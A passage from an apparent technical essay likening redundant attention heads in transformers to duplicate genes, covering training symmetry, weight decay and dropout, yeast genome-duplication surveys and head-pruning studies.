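Heads with equal weights therefore have equal gradients. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also store information about past gradients. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. If these averages are also equal for the two heads, both heads take the same step and are still equal at the next one, which is the symmetry lock.

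Training on random batches of text does not break the lock between identical heads, because both heads see the same batch and the argument holds for every batch. In *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), Chen, Kunin and colleagues proved the same for pairs of neurons in feed-forward networks, whatever the batch size or learning rate, and expected much of their theory to carry over to transformers. Conversely, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that under gradient flow, idealized training with infinitely small steps, units that start out different never become exactly identical in finite time. Randomly initialized heads can become nearly identical, but they are exactly identical only if one is copied from the other.

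Two copies part if their output weights differ. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at position $i$, and $z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$ for the average of the vectors that the head attends to. The gradients for one head's value and output weights are then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V}=\sum_i W_O^{\top} g_i\, z_i^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_O}=\sum_i g_i\,(W_V z_i)^{\top}.$$

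If two heads share everything except $W_O$, they get the same gradient for $W_O$ but different gradients for their value weights. For example, a copy whose output weights start at zero gets no gradient for its value weights at the first step, while the original does.

Noise can also make identical heads differ, provided it reaches them separately. A small random change to one copy's weights is enough, and so is dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. When dropout switches off one head and leaves its copy on, only the copy gets a gradient from the loss, so the two are no longer equal.

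### Whether a small difference grows

Breaking the lock does not guarantee that the heads will diverge. Suppose their weights are $a+\delta$ and $a-\delta$, with $\delta$ small. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

$$L(a+\delta,a-\delta)\approx L(a,a)+\delta^{\top}(H_{\text{same}}-H_{\text{cross}})\,\delta ,$$

where $H_{\text{same}}$ contains the second derivatives within one head and $H_{\text{cross}}$ those between the two. If some direction of $\delta$ makes the last term negative, the loss falls as the heads move apart, and plain gradient descent makes the difference grow exponentially. If no direction does, the difference shrinks or stays.

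Heads thus part where having two different heads lowers the loss, much as genes do in escape from adaptive conflict.

Random batches can pull near-copies together. The noise in the difference between two heads vanishes when they are equal, so for near-copies it is roughly proportional to the difference. If each step multiplies the difference by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability, the average factor is 1. But one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the original difference, so over time the difference almost certainly shrinks. Chen and colleagues show that such noise can hold units together even where the loss favours separating them. The effect grows with the learning rate and weakens with larger batches. They also observed neurons in trained networks collapsing towards identical copies, and *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) derives a similar tendency from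 the symmetry alone.

It is doubtful how far this applies to attention heads. According to *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026), noise that is equally strong in all directions can trap near-copies by itself only if they differ in very few directions. Otherwise, the loss or weight decay has to pull them together. Two heads in GPT-2 small can differ in a great many directions, since each has about 197,000 weights, but real gradient noise is far from equally strong in all of them.

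Gene conversion is a stronger version of this force in genomes. A cell overwrites part of one gene with the sequence of its duplicate, which can keep the two alike for a long time.

### Distinct heads cannot replace each other exactly

Two heads that differ may still seem interchangeable. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove a limit on this. For each head $h$, let $M_h=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ be its attention matrix, which fixes all its scores, and let $B_h=W_O W_V$ be the matrix that fixes what it writes. Suppose the heads of a layer cancel out, so that

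$$\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,B_h\,x_j=0$$

for every possible input of every length. If no two attention matrices are equal, then every $B_h$ must be zero.

This means the other heads can't exactly replace a deleted head, unless two heads have the same attention matrix, in which case either can take over the other's output. Suppose we delete head 1 and change what the others write from $B_h$ to $B'_h$, and the layer still computes the same function. Subtracting the new layer from the old one leaves a sum that is always zero, in which head 1 has the matrix $B_1$ and the others have $B_h-B'_h$. By the theorem, all of these matrices are zero, so head 1 never wrote anything.

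Tran and colleagues' summary of the result, that each head plays "its own unique role", is true only in a weak sense. The theorem covers all possible inputs, including sequences of vectors that no text would produce, and it counts any difference between two attention matrices, however small. For example, a head that attends to the previous word and a head that attends to the last capitalized word do the same thing on a list of names, but not in ordinary prose. Redundancy between distinct heads is therefore approximate and depends on the text, so a head may appear to be a spare when tested on one kind of text but not on another.

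A second theorem shows that, under mild conditions that random initialization normally meets, two sets of weights give the same layer only if their heads are the same up to order and a change of coordinates inside each head. Such a change alters the query and key weights together so that $M_h$ stays the same, and the value and output weights together so that $B_h$ stays the same. It resembles a silent mutation, which alters a gene's DNA but not its protein. Researchers looking for duplicate heads should therefore compare $M_h$ and $B_h$, not the raw weights.

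Heads that match only in these products are not generally locked. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps depend on the coordinates used to express the weights.

### How heads specialize in models simple enough to solve

In ordinary training, heads start from different random weights. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, calculate how the heads then change during training in a simplified model. Each input is a short sequence of noise vectors, one of which also carries a signal, and the task is to return that vector. Each head scores the positions with a single trainable vector, and the model averages the heads' outputs.

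In one version, the signal has two parts, one constant and one that flips sign at random between inputs. Two heads first both align with the constant part, which takes about 1 unit of training time when the vectors have 10,000 dimensions. They begin to separate only at about time 10, when each aligns with one sign of the flipping part.

The delay follows from the exponential growth described above. The heads start with a tiny difference along the flipping part, proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, where $\eta$ is the scale of the initial weights and $D$ the number of dimensions. If the difference grows at rate $c$, it becomes noticeable after a time of about

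$$\frac{1}{c}\log\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}.$$

When the signal has more parts, heads learn the strongest first and the weaker ones in later stages. With standard softmax, they learn combinations, such as the first part plus the second or the first minus the second, rather than one part each.

Unlike duplicate genes, randomly initialized heads share no ancestor, but here training gives them a shared function before making them diverge. Early training could therefore produce something like a duplicate pair without copying, at least for tasks that have an easy part every head can learn.

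Whether heads specialize depends on the amount of data as well as the training time. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies the same task with a fixed set of examples and a penalty on large weights. When the penalty is large enough and there are few examples, the best solution has two identical heads. Above a critical number of examples, the heads specialize.

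With a weak penalty, the heads in an intermediate range differ only because they fit accidents of the training examples. Neither head has learned the flipping part, so their different attention patterns do not reflect any division of useful work. The calculation relies on an unproven assumption from statistical physics, but its results matched simulated training.

Catteau and colleagues also trained small versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on text collections of different sizes. Heads that track grammatical relations appeared abruptly once the collection was large enough. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the same mechanism produced the result. If it did, heads may stay redundant because the data do too little to make them diverge.

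### What happens to the leftover heads

When the single-location model has more heads than signal parts, some heads are left over. In a test with eight heads and four parts, Sagitova and colleagues could remove about four heads, roughly the difference between the two numbers, without much loss.

These spare heads add noise when they find nothing relevant, because their attention weights must still sum to one. A trainable scale on each head's output helps only partly, because the scale is the same for every input and a head may be useful on only some inputs. Changing softmax so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one reduces the error, because the head can then switch off when it has nothing to contribute.

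Harm from a defective gene copy slows the decay of the pair, but harm from a useless head in a network should speed up that head's decay, because the gradient can reduce its output directly. However, the model lacks some of the ways a real transformer can do this, such as full value matrices that can filter out irrelevant content.

Spare heads do no such harm in another solvable task, in-context linear regression. A prompt gives pairs of numbers $(x, y)$ related by an unknown linear rule, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that the heads fall into two groups. Positive heads attend more to examples that resemble the new $x$, while negative heads attend more to examples unlike it and contribute with the opposite sign. Each head's output also includes the plain average of the $y$ values, which is unwanted,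 but adding the two groups' outputs cancels this average and leaves a good estimate of the linear rule.

Two heads therefore perform better than one, but He and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than two perform no better. The extra heads join one of the groups, with query-key weights of nearly the same strength as the others. Heads in a group so have nearly the same attention pattern and can divide the output among themselves in any proportion. The extra heads persist even though they don't improve performance, which resembles compensatory drift more than dosage selection.

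When attention is trained on several regression tasks at once, different heads take on different tasks if heads outnumber tasks, but single heads handle several if there are somewhat more tasks than heads. Having more separable jobs thus favours a division of labour, as it does for duplicate genes, but only while there are enough heads to cover them.

### Reasons to start with many heads

In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) gives one reason a layer may need many heads from the start, even if many end up redundant. A layer stores relations between items, such as "this word should attend to that one", in its query and key weights. A model usually has many more items than dimensions, so their vectors overlap and the stored relations interfere with one another. The interference within a head grows with the number of relations assigned to it, so splitting the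 same total query-key width among several smaller heads lets the layer store more relations, even if each item only needs to attend to one other.

Experiments confirmed the advantage, including in a one-layer transformer that used fixed word vectors from GPT-2. Adler suggests that heads are removable when a model has more capacity than it uses, and that storing an important relation in several heads reduces noise. The second effect would be a form of dosage selection, since every copy improves the result. But this suggestion is an interpretation of other researchers' pruning results, and the experiments did not test whether redundant heads reduce noise in a large language model.

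Extra heads may also improve the odds that at least one starts with weights that let it learn. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained an older kind of network with attention to copy shuffled lists of 40 words. One head is enough for this task, but whether it learns depends on its initial weights. They then combined eight heads whose initial weights were known to be good or bad. The model usually failed when all eight were bad but usually learned when one was good.

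If each head's random start is good with probability $p$, at least one of eight heads has a good start with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. For $p=0.3$ this is 94%. Bacteria with many copies of a gene have a similar advantage. Once one head has learned the job, the others may no longer be needed. Some of them may never have done the job, so they need not be decayed duplicates.

### How fast weight decay shrinks an unused head

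At each step, AdamW subtracts a gradient-based term from every weight and also subtracts $\gamma\lambda$ times the weight itself, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe $\lambda=0.1$ as a kind of default for language models. If the gradient term is zero, a weight $w$ follows

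$$w_t=(1-\gamma\lambda)^t\,w_0\approx e^{-\gamma\lambda t}\,w_0 .$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003, the weight loses 0.003% per step and halves in $\ln 2/0.00003$, or about 23,000 steps. The head's output depends on the product $W_O W_V$. Both factors shrink, so the product halves in about 11,600 steps. The attention scores halve just as fast, which makes the head's attention increasingly even.

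After 100,000 steps at this rate, a weight shrinks to 5% of its original size and the product to 0.25%. But learning rates usually fall during training. If the learning rate follows a cosine curve from 0.0003 to zero over the same 100,000 steps, its average is half as high, and the product shrinks only to about 5%. A short run may therefore end before an unused head has faded.

Zero gradients are also a strong assumption. AdamW divides a weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even tiny random gradients produce noticeable steps, unless they are so small that the constant added to prevent division by zero dominates the divisor. For a weight whose gradients are pure noise, random steps and decay balance at a typical size of about $\sqrt{\gamma/2\lambda}$. With the same settings this is 0.04, whereas most of GPT-2's weights started at about 0.02. A head that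 receives only noise could therefore keep changing without its weights shrinking toward zero.

Without weight decay, a weight with no gradient does not change, so an unused head does not erode the way an unused gene does through mutation. Noisy gradients can alter the head, but it still produces some output, whereas random changes to a gene mostly destroy its function. If the head's output starts to raise the loss, the gradient opposes it.

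A duplicate gene usually works until one mutation disables it and then rarely recovers, whereas a head fades gradually and can grow back if it becomes useful again. A head can't grow back if its value and output weights are all exactly zero, because the gradient for each matrix, given earlier, contains the other matrix as a factor, so both gradients are zero. This state is the nearest equivalent of deleting a gene, but exponential decay only approaches it.

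### Whether weight decay prefers one head to two

A redundant head may still do useful work, in which case its gradients are not zero. We then need to know whether weight decay favours one head doing all the work or several sharing it.

In the simplest kind of output, a rank-one write, a head reads one direction of the stream and writes another with strength $s$. If its value weights have size $a$ and its output weights size $b$, then $ab=s$. Weight decay acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of squared weights, $a^2+b^2$, which for a given $s$ has a minimum of $2s$ when $a=b=\sqrt{s}$. If $n$ heads share the write with strengths that add up to $s$, their minimum penalties add up to $2s_1+2s_2+\dots+2s_n=2s$. The minimum penalty on value and output weights is therefore the same however many heads share the write.

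Query and key weights do make a difference. Every head needs its own set to attend to the right place, and sharing the write does not make them smaller. If one set costs $2q$, the total penalty is

$$2s+2nq ,$$

which is lowest for a single head. Weight decay should therefore favour the loss of redundant heads, although only through the weights that direct attention.

Training may also widen a difference in strength between two redundant heads. The gradient that maintains a head's query and key weights is proportional to how much the head writes to the residual stream, but weight decay is not. The weaker head should therefore lose its focus first, contribute less and then weaken further. AdamW reduces this effect by rescaling gradients, and the argument fails if several heads together reduce noise or if the job needs no focused attention.

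The first half of the argument rests on a general result from *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove that when a network multiplies two matrices together, penalizing their squared entries amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of the product's singular values, which are the strengths of the separate directions it acts on. For a rank-one write, the nuclear norm is $s$.

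They show that in a simple linear network, this penalty lowers each strength by $\lambda$ and removes any direction whose strength was already below $\lambda$. Krakauer and Nowak's condition for a spare gene sets a similar threshold.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Kobayashi and colleagues trained models with 125 million weights and found that stronger weight decay reduced the rank (roughly, the number of directions that matter) of both the query-key and value-output products. The effect was already noticeable at the common setting of 0.1. In models with about a billion weights, Han and colleagues found both products close to full rank at 0.1. Raising the decay to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-output product.

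That greater sensitivity of query and key weights is compatible with the argument. But rank is a property of each individual head, and neither experiment counted how many heads did the same job. Weight decay clearly can remove weak directions, but these experiments don't show whether, at its usual setting, it also reduces groups of redundant heads to one.

### How random dropping rewards spares

Dropping whole heads at random during training has the opposite effect. Suppose several heads can do the same job, one is enough, and training switches each off with probability $p$ at every step. If the model's loss rises by $\Delta$ whenever none of them is active, $n$ heads have an expected cost of $\Delta p^n$. The $n$-th head lowers this cost by

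$$\Delta\,p^{\,n-1}(1-p),$$

and it is worth keeping if this is more than the weight-decay penalty it adds. The formula closely matches Krakauer and Nowak's condition $d^{\,n-1}>u$ for genes whose products sometimes fail. The additional factor $1-p$ is there because the new head can be off too.

However, heads in one layer add their outputs, so it is more natural to assume that each contributes a share than that one head is enough. Suppose the layer should write a total of 1 and $n$ heads contribute equally. If each head is dropped with probability $p$, training usually scales up the active heads by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average output right. The expected squared error is then $p/\big((1-p)n\big)$, which also falls as $n$ increases. The following values are for $p=0.1$.

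| Heads able to do the job | Chance that none is active | Squared error if they share the output equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.028 |

For a fixed number of heads, error is lowest when all heads contribute equally. Dropout therefore separates exact copies at first but then favors keeping them on the same job in similar amounts. The copies persist because some can compensate if others fail, not because more output is needed.

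Shared work of this kind does not produce a backup head in the strict sense, which is a head that responds to another's absence. Only a head in a later layer can do this, because heads in the same layer all read the stream before any of them has written to it. Training with dropped heads would reinforce this response in later heads. Such training cannot be the only origin of backup heads, since models trained without dropout also show self-repair.

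## Genome surveys: how many duplicates survive and in what form

A gene usually takes millions of years to decay, so biologists can rarely watch it happen. They use the ages of duplicate pairs surviving in living genomes to estimate how fast duplicates disappear.

### Dating duplicates by silent mutations

Some mutations change a gene's DNA without changing its protein. Selection has little effect on these silent mutations, so they build up at a fairly steady rate, and the number of silent differences between two duplicates gives a rough age for the pair. Lynch and Conery (2000), in *The evolutionary fate and consequences of duplicate genes*, used this method to estimate the ages of duplicates in the genomes of several species.

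If duplicates arise at a steady rate $B$ and each pair loses a copy at rate $d$, the number of pairs of age $t$ is proportional to

$$B\,e^{-dt}.$$

The number of very young pairs then gives the birth rate, and the steepness of the decline gives the loss rate. Levasseur and Pontarotti recount that the youngest age classes tended to hold the most pairs in every species tested, and that the numbers dropped rapidly with age. Lynch and Conery put the average birth rate at 0.01 per gene per million years. At that rate, a genome of 20,000 genes would gain 200 new duplicates every million years. The vast majority fell silent within a few million years. The entry *Average time before silencing of one duplicate gene pair member in animals* in BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, gives about 4 million years. If the decay is exponential, the half-life is $4\ln 2$, or about 2.8 million years.

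Later work has lowered estimates of the birth rate. Gene conversion overwrites one duplicate with the other, which erases silent differences and makes old pairs look new. According to *Gene Duplication and Ectopic Gene Conversion in Drosophila*, this places too many pairs in the youngest age classes and so inflates estimates of both birth and loss. *Duplication and Gene Conversion in the Drosophila melanogaster Genome* avoids the problem by using the family tree of related species. It estimates 0.001 duplications per gene per million years in fruit flies, about a tenth of the estimate based on silent differences, and reports that the older method overestimates the rate in yeast about a hundredfold. *Quantifying the major mechanisms of recent gene duplications* puts the human rate between 0.00008 and 0.0003, at least thirty times below Lynch and Conery's average.

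The clock based on silent differences can also mislead in the human genome. *Early evolutionary history and genomic features of gene duplicates* examined 184 young pairs, over 40% of which had no silent differences. More than half had fewer silent differences than is typical between human and chimpanzee genes, which would date these duplications to after the two species separated. But 56% of the pairs seem to exist in chimpanzees too, so some are probably older than they look. Leaving out the 26 sets with signs of gene conversion did not change the steep decline in the number of duplicates with age.

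Heavy early loss therefore looks real, but the half-life is uncertain. The estimate also assumes that duplicates arise at a constant rate, which Hurles (2004), in *Gene Duplication*, considers highly unlikely. A recent surge in duplication would produce the same excess of young pairs even if few of them lost a copy.

### The doubled genome of baker's yeast

A whole-genome duplication avoids much of this difficulty, because all the pairs date from the same event. Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, went through one about 100 million years ago. Kellis, Birren and Lander (2004), in *Proof and evolutionary analysis of ancient genome duplication*, showed this by sequencing *Kluyveromyces waltii*, a related yeast whose lineage split off before the duplication.

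Most stretches of the *K. waltii* genome match two stretches in baker's yeast. Each of the two stretches contains only some of the *K. waltii* genes, in the same order, but together they contain nearly all of those genes. In 47 of these double matches, no gene survives in two copies, so nobody could have recognized these duplications from the baker's yeast genome alone.

Kellis and colleagues estimate that 88% of the duplicated genes in baker's yeast went back to a single copy. The extra copies disappeared in many small deletions of about two genes each, and the two sister regions typically lost similar numbers of genes. Despite the genome doubling, baker's yeast now has only about 10% more genes than *K. waltii*.

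No single rate of loss fits these numbers. If yeast pairs lasted 4 million years on average, as animal pairs do, the share still intact after 100 million years would be $e^{-25}$, or practically none. The actual share of 12% would require an average of 47 million years if the risk of loss were constant. More plausibly, most unprotected pairs disappeared early and selection came to protect the rest. This agrees with Lynch and Conery's finding that the few long-term survivors are under strong selection against further change.

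The yeast pairs may not have started as exact copies. *In a rethink of yeasts double genome*, from Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, describes evidence that many of them began to diverge long before the genome doubled, which suggests that two species hybridized. If so, hybridization brought together genes that already differed, although each pair still descended from one ancestral gene.

### One fast copy and one slow copy

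Kellis and colleagues identified 457 surviving pairs and compared each protein's rate of evolution with that of the same protein in *K. waltii*. In 76 pairs, one or both copies had evolved at least 50% faster than the *K. waltii* protein, and in 95% of these, only one copy had sped up. Another 60 pairs had a copy that evolved unusually slowly, and the remaining 321 met neither criterion.

Kellis and colleagues took the lopsided pairs, where one copy evolved faster than the other, as strong support for Ohno's model, in which one copy keeps the old function and the other is free to change. For example, the protein Orc1 binds to the places where DNA copying starts, and its faster-evolving duplicate Sir3 keeps certain genes switched off. They infer that Sir3's function is the newer one.

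Deletion experiments in yeast were consistent with this. In 115 pairs, one copy had evolved at least 50% faster than the other. Deleting the slower copy killed the yeast in 18% of cases, about the average for all yeast genes, but deleting the faster copy never did. This suggests that the faster copy usually cannot replace the slower one. The yeast may survive losing the faster copy because the slower one can replace it, or because the faster copy has no function in the rich medium used for the tests.

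The 95% figure applies to only a sixth of the surviving pairs. In *Asymmetric Sequence Divergence of Duplicate Genes*, Conant and Wagner found lopsided protein evolution, where one copy changes faster than the other, in 20–30% of duplicate pairs across four genomes. The more lopsided a pair was, the more its proteins had changed relative to its silent sites. They think this mostly reflects weaker selection on one copy. Fast evolution is poor evidence of a new function, because a gene that is gradually losing its function also evolves fast.

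The slower copy has sometimes evolved quickly too. *A burst of protein sequence evolution* (2007) compared 85 genes that four yeast species all kept in duplicate with 808 that had returned to a single copy in all four, and estimated their rates of evolution over separate intervals since the doubling. During roughly the first 10 million years, the faster copies evolved at about 5.4 times the rate of comparable single genes and the slower copies at 2.2 times. The slower copies later returned to nearly the normal rate, but the faster ones stayed above it. Kellis and colleagues had averaged rates over the whole period, which can hide a short burst in the slower copy.

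### How much overlap remains

To find out whether two duplicate genes can still perform each other's functions, researchers have to remove each copy separately and then both together, because protein sequences do not show this.

Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, measured the growth of yeast strains that lacked one or both genes of a duplicate pair. They found substantial redundancy even after about 100 million years, in pairs from small duplications as well as from the whole-genome duplication. *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that 11% of the worm gene pairs tested were partially redundant and that such redundancy can last more than 80 million years.

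*Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed survey. The researchers studied duplicate pairs that yeast can live without, where deleting both copies may do little visible harm. To find out what these genes do, they also disabled a third gene and looked for combinations that slowed growth more than the separate effects would predict.

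Suppose yeast needs a certain job done only when gene X is missing. If one duplicate does this job alone, deleting that duplicate and X together causes unexpected harm. If either duplicate can do it, the harm appears only when both duplicates and X are gone. Kuzmin and colleagues therefore counted the harmful two-gene interactions $D$ and three-gene interactions $T$ for each pair and calculated

$$\text{trigenic interaction fraction}=\frac{T}{D+T}.$$

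Duplicates with a low fraction mostly do separate work. For instance, *SKI7* and *HBS1* both help destroy faulty genetic messages, but they respond to different faults. A high fraction means that the duplicates' work overlaps, as with *MRS3* and *MRS4*, which both carry iron into mitochondria and have a fraction of about 0.85.

Kuzmin and colleagues tested about 540,000 double and 257,000 triple mutants, which let them calculate the fraction for 161 pairs. The values formed two clusters, separated at about 0.4. Their catalogue lists 551 surviving pairs, more than the catalogue by Kellis and colleagues.

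| Result | Pairs | Share of all surviving pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly diverged (fraction below 0.4) | 114 | 21% |
| Largely redundant (fraction above 0.4) | 47 | 9% |
| Screened, but with too few interactions to classify | 79 | 14% |
| Not screened | 311 | 56% |

Among the classified pairs, 71% had mostly diverged and 29% were largely redundant. These percentages may not hold for the other pairs. The unscreened pairs include some in which deleting both copies kills the cell, and these are among the most redundant. The 79 unclassified pairs tend to belong to larger gene families, so other family members may compensate when both copies are deleted. The fraction also doesn't distinguish subfunctionalization from neofunctionalization, since both give the two genes separate functions.

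Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025) also question how Kuzmin and colleagues scored three-gene interactions. In *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, they object that the scoring assumes the effects of mutations multiply but measures departures from this by subtraction. Suppose each single deletion is harmless, two of the three double deletions reduce growth to 70% of normal, and the third double deletion is harmless. The subtractive formula predicts 40% growth for the triple mutant, because it subtracts 30% twice. The multiplicative formula predicts $0.7\times0.7$, or 49%. A triple mutant that grows at 45% therefore does better than the subtractive formula predicts but worse than the multiplicative formula predicts.

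When Chitra and colleagues rescored nearly 8,000 three-gene interactions from this survey and an earlier one, 12% changed sign. The new scores added nearly 500 harmful interactions, concentrated among genes with other signs of redundancy. The count of 47 largely redundant pairs may therefore be too low.

Some proteins move within the cell when their duplicate is missing. *PARPAL*, a database of where yeast proteins go after their duplicates are deleted, includes the redundant pair *GGA1* and *GGA2*, which work in the Golgi, the cell's sorting station for proteins. When *GGA2* is missing, the Gga1 protein moves to the Golgi in compensation, which resembles a backup head. In the diverged pair *SKN7* and *HMS2*, the Hms2 protein leaves the nucleus when *SKN7* is missing, which suggests that it depends on its duplicate rather than backing it up.

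### Why some pairs never fully separate

Kuzmin and colleagues argue that many redundant pairs cannot diverge further because their functions depend on overlapping parts of the protein, which they call entanglement. The alternative is that these pairs are just slow to diverge.

A simulation tested the idea using genes of fixed length, in which each function occupied a random stretch and the stretches could overlap. It duplicated each gene and added random damage, which disabled every function that used the damaged position. A lineage died if both copies lost the same original function. The simulation ran until neither copy could tolerate any more damage.

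When a gene's functions hardly overlapped, the two copies tended to divide them. When the functions overlapped almost completely, a single mutation disabled most of a copy's functions, and that copy usually decayed. With moderate overlap, many pairs divided some functions but shared others, and this state was stable.

The stable state arises as it does in Force and colleagues' example of overlapping regulatory elements, but here the overlap is within the protein. Suppose a protein carries several substances, and one copy loses the ability to carry one of them while the other copy loses the ability to carry a different one. The cell then needs both copies, so both must keep their common structure and any function that depends only on it.

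Data from real proteins give the idea some support. In pairs with a high trigenic interaction fraction, the same positions were more often conserved in both copies, as expected if both still needed the same structure. The match was even closer in pairs where losing both copies is lethal. This is a correlation, however. The simulation also allowed only damaging mutations, so it leaves out beneficial ones that might help two copies diverge.

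Attention heads could be entangled too. A head's entire output depends on its attention pattern, so two functions that use the same pattern are harder to separate than two that use different ones. But unlike the simulated genes, a head can change its pattern and its output weights together during training.

### More product, or less from each copy

Dosage selection probably explains why some duplicates survived. Of the 60 slowly evolving pairs that Kellis and colleagues found, 25 encode parts of ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, which yeast needs in large numbers. In most of the 60 pairs, the two proteins are nearly identical.

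However, gene conversion is a second cause of their similarity. In about half of these pairs, the two copies are more alike than either is to its counterpart in a closely related species, so gene conversion must have overwritten one with the other after the species separated. Without it, the copies might have diverged further even if yeast benefits from having both.

Dosage does not explain redundancy in general. Kuzmin and colleagues found likely dosage pairs among both the redundant and the diverged duplicates. Dean and colleagues found no evidence that two duplicates together support much more growth in rich medium than the ancestral gene did.

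Two copies might instead survive through hypofunctionalization, in which each becomes too weak to do the job alone. *A burst of protein sequence evolution* proposes this as an important reason why yeast kept so many pairs. Both copies changed quickly after the doubling, and slightly harmful mutations are a more likely cause than many useful ones in both. Hypofunctionalization would also fit Dean and colleagues' result, since two weakened copies may together do no more than the original did.

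Such a pair is only temporarily safe, because a later mutation can restore one copy to full strength and make the other expendable again. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from protein sequences rather than measurements of protein activity.

Expression can change while the protein stays much the same. The yeast genes *YEF3* and *HEF3* encode proteins that are 92% identical, but yeast expresses *HEF3* at a much lower level. Kellis and colleagues found 32 pairs in which one copy's DNA had changed quickly but its protein had not. They attribute this to weaker selection on that copy, though some weakly expressed copies may have their own use. *PYK2*, for example, is more active when the cell breaks down little sugar.

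### Limits of studying survivors

Genes that survive in duplicate already differed from other genes before they were duplicated. Davis and Petrov (2004), in *Preferential Duplication of Conserved Proteins in Eukaryotic Genomes*, found that in yeast and worms, selection had constrained these genes 25–50% more tightly than genes that left no duplicates. Differences between duplicates and single genes can therefore reflect which kinds of genes survive in duplicate rather than an effect of duplication. *Duplication and retention biases of essential and non essential genes* notes a similar problem with knockouts, since deleting a duplicate may do little harm because the ancestral gene was never essential rather than because the other copy compensates.

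A gene can also look idle because it isn't needed under the laboratory conditions tested. Kuzmin and colleagues examined 63 pairs in which one copy had far fewer interactions than the other. In 22 of them, the copy with fewer interactions showed signs of a role under other conditions, such as during spore formation or when glucose is absent.

Researchers also have to infer what the ancestral gene did. As Charles Boone, who co-led the yeast survey, said in the University of Minnesota's *When two are better than one* (2020), "None of us were there to see what really happened with these genes." Researchers usually rely on a relative with one copy, but that relative has been evolving for just as long, so its gene may have gained or lost functions too. Expression is especially hard to interpret because it can drift without consequence.

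Even true redundancy need not come from a recent duplication. *Extensive non-redundancy in a recently duplicated developmental gene family* describes two worm genes, *wrt-3* and *wrt-9*, that are unexpectedly redundant given their places in the family tree. This may be because each specialized separately in building the worm's outer layer. Two redundant heads in a trained model could likewise have developed the same function independently.

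### The pattern that heads would have to match

If redundant heads behave like duplicate genes, most pairs that once did the same job should end with one head doing almost nothing. Where two heads have diverged, one should often have moved much further from their shared starting point than the other. Some pairs should remain partly interchangeable late in training, though each head also does work the other cannot.

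Attention heads that have stopped working should be easier to count in a transformer than lost duplicate genes are in a genome. Yeast has lost most of its duplicate genes, and biologists had to compare its genome with another species' to work out where they had been. Training does not remove heads from a transformer's architecture, so even a head that no longer does anything can still be counted.

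## Pruning studies: how many heads a trained model can lose

Two 2019 studies established that a trained transformer can lose many of its attention heads. Later papers often overstate these findings.

### Removing heads from a finished model

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested two models. One translated English into French and had three kinds of attention: within the source sentence (the encoder), within the translation so far (the decoder), and from the translation back to the source. Each kind had 6 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 288 heads. The other was BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Michel and colleagues removed a head by setting its output to zero, without training the models any further.

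"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first reports the effect of removing heads one at a time from a trained translation model. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. Removing a single head changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and four of those removals raised it. The largest change was a drop of 0.53 points. At the significance level used, about one of the 96 heads would pass the test by chance.

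Next they reduced one layer at a time to its best head and left the other layers unchanged. This did not significantly hurt BERT's performance for any layer. The same was true of most layers in the translation model, but reducing the last layer of attention from the translation to the source lowered the model's score by 13.56 points.

*Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) summarizes this work as showing that often "a single head per layer is sufficient". That is true only when one layer is pruned at a time. When Michel and colleagues removed heads across the whole model, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. On some other tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60%. They state that neither model could be reduced to one head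 per layer without retraining or a substantial loss of performance.

In their results, the effects of removing heads one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many together. With a fifth of the encoder heads left, the BLEU score fell to around 30. Yet the changes from removing each of the 96 encoder heads separately add up to a gain of about 2.6 points, so if the effects simply accumulated, the model would translate better with no encoder heads.

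### Two redundant heads and two idle heads

A small example shows how removing heads separately can raise the loss only a little, while removing them together raises it a lot. Suppose a model chooses between two words by giving each a score. If the right word's score leads by $m$, the model assigns that word a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Heads A and B each add 4 to the lead. Heads C and D add nothing, and neither does the rest of the model.

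| Heads removed | Lead of the right word | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100% | 0.0003 |
| A or B | 4 | 100% | 0.018 |
| A and B | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| C or D | 8 | 100% | 0.0003 |
| C and D | 8 | 100% | 0.0003 |

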